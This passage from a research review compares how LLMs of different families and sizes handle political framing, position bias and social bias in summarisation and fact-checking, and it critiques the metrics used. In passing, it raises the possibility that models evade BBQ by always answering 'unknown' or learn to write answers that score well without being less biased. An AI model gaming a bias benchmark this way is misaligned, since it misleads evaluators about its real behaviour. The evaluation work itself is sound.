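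*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* used more realistic packets, usually of eight passages on related topics. Across five shuffles of each packet, Qwen 3.5 9B gave the same verdict every time on only 200 of 300 claims. Taking the majority verdict raised correct answers from 186 to 196 (a gain of 3.3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.7). This requires five calls per claim but no access to the model's internals. If only one call is possible, a checker should remove irrelevant documents and keep the strongest evidence away from the middle of the packet.

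### Languages and kinds of claim

Saju and colleagues gave the models no evidence in their multilingual comparison, so the results show where a checker most needs it. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 50% of Serbian claims and 46% of Arabic ones, but on only 17% of German and 13% of Dutch ones. It also did worse on claims about the economy and environment (37% wrong) than on those about health and pandemics (22%).

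All five models were 10 to 19 points less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-4o, for example, scored 65% on facts and 79% on opinions. This is consistent with what Saju and colleagues suspect, that models rely on tone, which would be a newer form of judging a claim by its wording. The gap could also arise if more of the opinions were false and the models tended to answer "false", but the comparison does not include the share of false claims in each group.

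Even when models are given evidence, their accuracy differs between languages. With intact articles, Shah's Llama model correctly refuted 80% of false claims in English and 71% in German, but only 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B did better than Llama in Greek (47%) and Romanian (34%), but worse in English (58%). Machine translation into English raised Llama's score to 64% for the Greek claims and 51% for the Romanian ones. The claims differ between languages, so difficulty may explain part of the remaining gap. Translation is still an easy first step for a small model that is weak in a language.

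## Whether results carry over between model families and sizes

A debiasing method can help one model and harm another. On reviews, the five prompts that Alessa and colleagues tested helped Phi-3-mini, harmed Llama-3.2-3B and hardly affected Llama-3-8B, so even two models from the same family can respond differently.

The published version does not seem to compare summary methods on any models beyond the preprint's Llama and Phi models. Its abstract lists five model families for the measurements but three for the 18 remedies, and Alessa and colleagues described the added Qwen and Gemma runs to the reviewers as "baseline evaluations".

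### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test uses the same texts, target length and judge for every model. It also needs an untreated run of each model under the same conditions. Suppose a method leaves model A with a framing-change rate of 20% and model B with 18%. If A started at 30% and B at 15%, the method lowered A's rate by 10 percentage points and raised B's by 3, even though B has the lower final rate.

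Comparing the two changes involves four measured rates, each with its own sampling error. With 1,000 texts and rates near 20%, the standard error of the difference between the changes is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1000}} \approx 0.025$$

Without a paired analysis, the two models' responses must therefore differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

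The test should also use several measures at once, because a method can improve one and damage another.

### Thirteen models on the same news

*When Bigger Isn't Better*, from April 2026, comes closest to such a test. The researchers built the FairNews dataset from an archive of American journalism. It contains 742 complete articles about 181 events, with three to nine articles per event, including at least one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The political labels come from AllSides, a company that rates publishers, so a balanced article in a left-leaning newspaper still counts as left.

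The 13 models belong to the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and range from 1 to 72 billion parameters. The four Llama models come from three different releases, so differences between them may reflect version as well as size. Each model summarised every event with the articles in random order, and again with the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first.

| Measure | Meaning | Better when |
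|---|---|---|
| Neutralisation | Share of the summary's sentences with a neutral tone | Higher |
| Equal Fairness | Gap between the most and least common political leaning among the sentences | Lower |
| Ratio Fairness | Distance between the mix of leanings in the articles and in the summary | Lower |
| Entity Coverage | Share of the names in the articles that also appear in the summary | Higher |
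| Entity Sentiment Similarity | Distance between the articles and the summary in their attitude to the two most frequent names | Lower |

A calm summary scores well on neutralisation even when its sources are heated. In one of the paper's examples, 38% of the source sentences are neutral, compared with 44% of the summary sentences, because the summary tones down angry quotations. The framing-change fraction could count this softening as a fault.

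Equal Fairness depends on summary length. If each sentence were equally likely to get any of the three labels, the gap would still average 0.28 for a 12-sentence summary and 0.40 for a six-sentence one. Average summary length ranged from about 250 to 400 words across models, so length may explain part of the difference between them.

### Is the middle size best?

The models produced these scores with a plain request for a summary. Bold marks the best score in each family.

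| Model | Neutralisation | Equal Fairness | Ratio Fairness | Entity Coverage | Entity Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.410 | 0.538 | 0.425 | 0.069 | 0.342 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.405 | 0.586 | **0.409** | 0.092 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-3 12B | **0.489** | **0.481** | 0.540 | **0.103** | **0.287** |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.452 | 0.578 | 0.517 | 0.091 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3 1B | 0.416 | **0.569** | 0.509 | 0.069 | 0.300 |
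| Llama-3 3B | 0.393 | 0.602 | 0.438 | 0.075 | 0.302 |
| Llama-3 8B | **0.441** | 0.590 | **0.413** | **0.082** | **0.287** |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.417 | 0.613 | 0.420 | 0.067 | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.481 | 0.068 | 0.320 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.356 | 0.585 | 0.423 | 0.086 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.411 | 0.553 | 0.470 | **0.093** | **0.282** |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.360 | 0.578 | **0.412** | **0.093** | 0.301 |
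| Qwen2.5 72B | **0.533** | **0.496** | 0.589 | 0.080 | 0.297 |

The paper concludes that mid-sized models offer the best balance of fairness and cost. The results for Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3 8B support this, since each leads its family on four of the five measures. The Qwen2.5 results are less clear, because its largest model has the best Neutralisation score of all 13 models and the worst Ratio Fairness.

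In all three families, the model that does best on Equal Fairness does worst on Ratio Fairness. The two goals can conflict when an event has more articles from one side. But 75 of the 181 events have exactly one article from each side, so an equal mix is also proportional for those events. The disagreement may therefore come partly from how the two are measured, since Equal Fairness counts the labels of single sentences, while Ratio Fairness uses the classifier's confidence about the whole summary.

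The researchers attribute 81% to 89% of the variation in each measure to model size. But most sizes occur in only one family, so the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between models. Faithfulness, as measured by AlignScore, followed a different pattern, rising with every step in size for Llama, from 0.357 to 0.455, but peaking at 12B for Gemma and 7B for Qwen.

The families also leaned in different directions. When the sources were evenly balanced, 66% of the content in Gemma-3 27B's summaries leaned right, while 54% of the content in Qwen2.5 1.5B's leaned left. A correction tuned on one of these models could make the other more biased. Centrist content made up between 4% and 22% of each of the 13 models' summaries, instead of a third. But one classifier produced all these labels, and if it rarely recognises centrist writing, it would undercount centrist content for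 every model. Running it on the source articles would show whether it misses centrist writing.

### Four prompts and a judge

The researchers tried four debiasing prompts and report the fairness results for the mid-sized model of each family:

- Debias Instruction asks the model to separate facts from opinions and balance the perspectives.
- Debias Persona tells the model that it is an unbiased summariser.
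- Structured Prompt gives guidelines, such as representing several sides and adding no opinions.
- Debias Reference names each article's publisher and political leaning, and asks for proportional coverage and a neutral tone.

No prompt improved every measure. The Structured Prompt gave the most consistent results across the three families, while the effects of the others varied from helpful to harmful depending on the model. Entity Coverage fell below the baseline in all three families, meaning the prompted summaries left out more of the people and organisations in the news. Debias Reference made summaries the most neutral but also reduced their word overlap with the source articles the most.

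The overlap scores look odd because each prompt lowers them by almost exactly the same amount for all nine Llama and Qwen models, whichever article comes first. The drop is about 0.009 for the instruction, 0.014 for the persona, 0.007 for the structured prompt and 0.038 for the reference prompt, and each drop varies by no more than about 0.001. The models' word choice was partly random, so separate runs should vary more than this. Someone should recompute the scores from the original summaries before anyone relies on them.

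The researchers also tested a form of output reranking. The largest model in each family compared pairs of summaries from all the family's models, and a majority vote decided which to keep. For Gemma, this improved Ratio Fairness but worsened most other measures. For Llama, it improved Equal Fairness and changed little else, and for Qwen it changed almost nothing.

The paper suggests that Gemma's judge was too small to follow the instructions, since it has 27 billion parameters and the other two judges have 70 and 72 billion. That is possible, but each family had its own judge and its own drafts, so the test can't show which caused the difference. Using one judge for all three families would settle this. The judges were also instructed to reward both equal and proportional representation, which can favour different summaries.

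### Attitudes to people and organisations

Neither the judge nor any of the prompts changed Entity Sentiment Similarity much. For this metric, a classifier labels each sentence's attitude towards a name as positive, neutral or negative, and a program compares the shares of each label in the articles and the summary. In one example, the articles are negative about the prosecutor Robert Mueller in 5% of sentences and the summary in 67%, a distance of 0.62. The summary's negative phrases include "controversial Russia investigation".

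The researchers suspect that models encode attitudes to particular people deep in their internal representations, where a prompt has little influence. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with their other results, because the same prompts did change the general tone of the summaries.

The wording of the prompts could explain this more simply. Three of the four never mention attitudes to people or organisations. Only Debias Reference includes instructions to preserve them, but it also includes instructions to use a neutral tone, and the two conflict if an article is hostile.

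Chance also limits how low the distance score can go. Suppose 40% of the articles' sentences about a senator are negative and the rest are neutral, and a summary mentions the senator in three sentences. Even if the model copied those three sentences at random from the articles, the distance would average 0.23. The 13 models scored between 0.28 and 0.34, so noise that no prompt could remove may account for much of the measured distance.

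The classifier may add errors of its own. In another example, it labels half of a summary's sentences about the lawyer Rudy Giuliani as negative, but those sentences mostly report that he criticised other people. The results show that prompts did not improve this score, but they are weaker evidence that prompts cannot preserve a source's attitude to a person.

### Does order still matter?

*When Bigger Isn't Better* also reports that the order of the articles had no significant effect in any of 195 tests. These compared random order with each of the three fixed openings, for 13 models and five measures.

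These measures would miss a preference for whichever article comes first. Suppose a model gives half of its summary to the first of three articles and a quarter to each of the others. The split between left, centre and right is 50/25/25 when the left-leaning article comes first and 25/25/50 when the right-leaning one does. The gap between the largest and smallest shares is 25 points in both cases, and also in random order, because some article always comes first. A direct test would check whether the left-leaning article gets more space when it comes first. The December 2025 study of articles about abortion made a comparison of this kind and found a clear advantage for the first article.

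In their October 2026 study of position bias, Li and colleagues tested newer and larger models on two other tasks. In the first, they put the correct answer to each of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions at A, then at B, C and D, and recorded how far accuracy varied. In the second, they put the document containing the answer at five different positions in a set of 20. The table gives the difference between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for English.

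| Model | Exam questions, direct answer | Exam questions, step-by-step reasoning | Finding a fact in 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Larger model size did not reliably remove sensitivity to position. When models answered directly, Qwen3-235B was more sensitive than Qwen3-8B. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced this sensitivity for most models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became almost insensitive to position in its thinking mode, where it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

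Performance in English did not always carry over to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy on exam questions varied by 20.8 points in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's varied by 2.2 points.

The documents caused smaller differences. Each position had only 500 questions, so gaps of 2 to 4 points could be largely due to chance. The other 19 documents were random passages, which are easier to ignore than several reports on the same event.

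To see why longer reasoning helped, Li and colleagues examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in thinking mode. In 25 cases the ordinary mode had failed to resolve conflicting information, and in 18 it had missed the most relevant document. The other 22 had no clear explanation.

The October study is good evidence that stronger models overlook less, but only indirect evidence that their summaries are balanced. Overlooking less should help with summaries, since a model can't report a point it missed. But a summariser also has to decide how much space each point deserves, which exam questions with one correct answer don't test. A model could find every fact in three articles and still build its summary around the first article.

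### Prompting against training

Tests of social bias allow a wider comparison of methods. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting and four training methods on seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, which was tested only with the prompting methods. It used ambiguous questions from BBQ and also FairMT-Bench, which measures bias in the last of five conversation turns. The score is the percentage of answers that a panel of automated judges classified as free of bias.

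Some of the names are familiar but refer to different methods here. Self-Help has the model rewrite the user's question to remove bias before answering it. Safe RLHF is reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Task Vector is a simpler form of task-vector negation that subtracts from the model only what a copy of it learned from biased answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ | Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ | Llama-3.1-8B, conversation | Qwen2.5-7B, conversation |
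|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 52.4 | 44.3 | 76.8 | 58.8 |
| Self-Awareness prompt | 52.6 | 46.7 | 89.2 | 94.2 |
| Self-Reflection prompt | 82.7 | 58.4 | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| Self-Help prompt | 95.5 | 80.7 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 82.8 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| SFT | 52.1 | 44.4 | 82.1 | 65.7 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 43.4 | 82.5 | 59.6 |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | 38.8 | 88.7 | 44.4 |
| Task Vector | 82.8 | 64.6 | 80.6 | 63.8 |

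On average, prompting beat training for every model that received both. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to weight the prompt more heavily than what they learned in training. In a further test with five sizes of Qwen2.5, the prompts worked better on larger models, while the effect of training stayed about the same.

The ranking of the prompts changed with the test. Self-Awareness, a short warning about bias, did not improve Llama-3.1-8B's score on BBQ but raised it by 12 points in conversation. Of the four prompts, Self-Help gave the model by far its best score on BBQ and its worst in conversation. A long conversation is harder to rewrite than a short question, and some rewritten questions had a different meaning.

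Training also affected the families differently. In an experiment where each training set covered one type of bias, SFT and DPO mostly helped Llama-3.1-8B and almost always harmed Qwen2.5-7B. Task Vector was the strongest training method on BBQ, but it damaged the models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on a reading comprehension test and by 34 points on a test of everyday cause and effect. The other training methods changed these scores by at most 3 points.

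The BBQ score gives credit for some answers that the text doesn't support. A question might mention someone who jogs and someone who uses a wheelchair, then ask which of them is productive. Both "unknown" and the wheelchair user count as unbiased answers, although the text gives no reason to choose either person. A model that picked between the two people at random would score 50, close to what six of the seven models scored without debiasing. Always answering "unknown" would score 100, so these results don't rule out the evasion that Yang and colleagues found.

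### Teaching a model to correct itself

Training may work better if it teaches a procedure. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, turning each into three steps for a model. In "stereotype replacement", for example, the model recognises a stereotype, reflects on why it may be wrong and replaces it with a fairer statement. Other exercises have the model imagine a person who defies the stereotype or take the viewpoint of someone the stereotype targets.

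The researchers delivered the exercises in three ways. They put a worked example in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 500 examples written by Llama-3.3-70B, or had the model apply the steps to its own first answer. They compared these methods and some combinations of them with 11 earlier methods on five tests of bias, using Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B.

Guided revision brought most of the improvement. Revision with and without fine-tuning held the top two places in the average ranking for all three models. Adding fine-tuning improved results further for Llama-3.1-8B, but revision alone ranked first for the two larger models. Fine-tuning without revision gave only a small and less consistent gain, and the choice of exercise made little difference.

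Unlike Task Vector, these methods left scores on reasoning tests about as high as before. Training on gender bias alone also reduced other kinds of bias in Llama-3.1-8B. These results carry over between models better than most, but three models from two families are a small sample. Revision also requires a second pass for every answer.

Sivakumar and colleagues, by contrast, found that self-revision slightly increased bias in Llama 3 8B. The explicit steps may explain the difference, since guided revision also beat Self-Debias, an earlier method that asks for an unbiased answer without giving steps. Raj and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models process social cues differently or have become better at writing answers that score well.

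### Why the task changes the ranking

Summarising a text requires different behaviour from answering questions about stereotypes. If an opinion article argues that women are too emotional to lead, an accurate summary has to report that argument. A model that applied stereotype replacement would substitute a fairer claim that the writer never made, making the summary less socially biased but unfaithful. Declining to answer is correct on an ambiguous BBQ question, but in summarisation it also leaves the reader without the content of the source.

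Results also depend on how closely the training data match the test. Xu and colleagues trained their models with SFT and DPO on short continuations that contradict a stereotype, such as a physicist who turns out to be a young woman, and tested them on questions and conversations. Ri, Deas and McKeown trained and tested on the same kind of political summary, and found that DPO beat every prompt. The two studies are compatible, since prompting may have an advantage when no suitable training examples exist, and training may have one when the examples closely resemble the intended use.

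### Which models the evidence covers

Many of the results on summaries and fact-checking come from models that are small or old by late 2026.

| Finding | Models behind it |
|---|---|
| Effects of the 15 summary methods on tone and primacy bias | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini |
| Effects of the three prompts for checking news from memory | The same three models |
| Gains in faithfulness from context-aware decoding | Models from 2023 or earlier, up to 30B, and later small models |
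| Better coverage of political views from reranking and DPO | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Fewer hallucinations after factuality-aware DPO | Seven models from 1B to 14B |
| More even coverage of viewpoints after FairPO | Three models from 7B to 9B |
| Mixed effects of debiasing prompts on political news | Gemma-3 12B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| More overgeneralisation after a request for accuracy | Ten chatbots and models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek |
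| Little sensitivity to position when finding facts | Up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, the most recent models in this table, did not write summaries for the October study, so its results don't measure how faithful a current leading model's summaries are.

Results from small models may overstate or understate how well a method works in larger ones. In *TrueBrief*, DPO lost its advantage over SFT in the larger Qwen2.5 models. In *BiasFreeBench*, prompts worked better in larger models of the same family. A developer with a large model might therefore gain less from fine-tuning and more from instructions than the small-model results suggest. But instructions can still backfire in a large model, as the request for accuracy did. Comparing outputs with and without a method on a few hundred of the developer's own texts would give better evidence than a ranking from another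 model.
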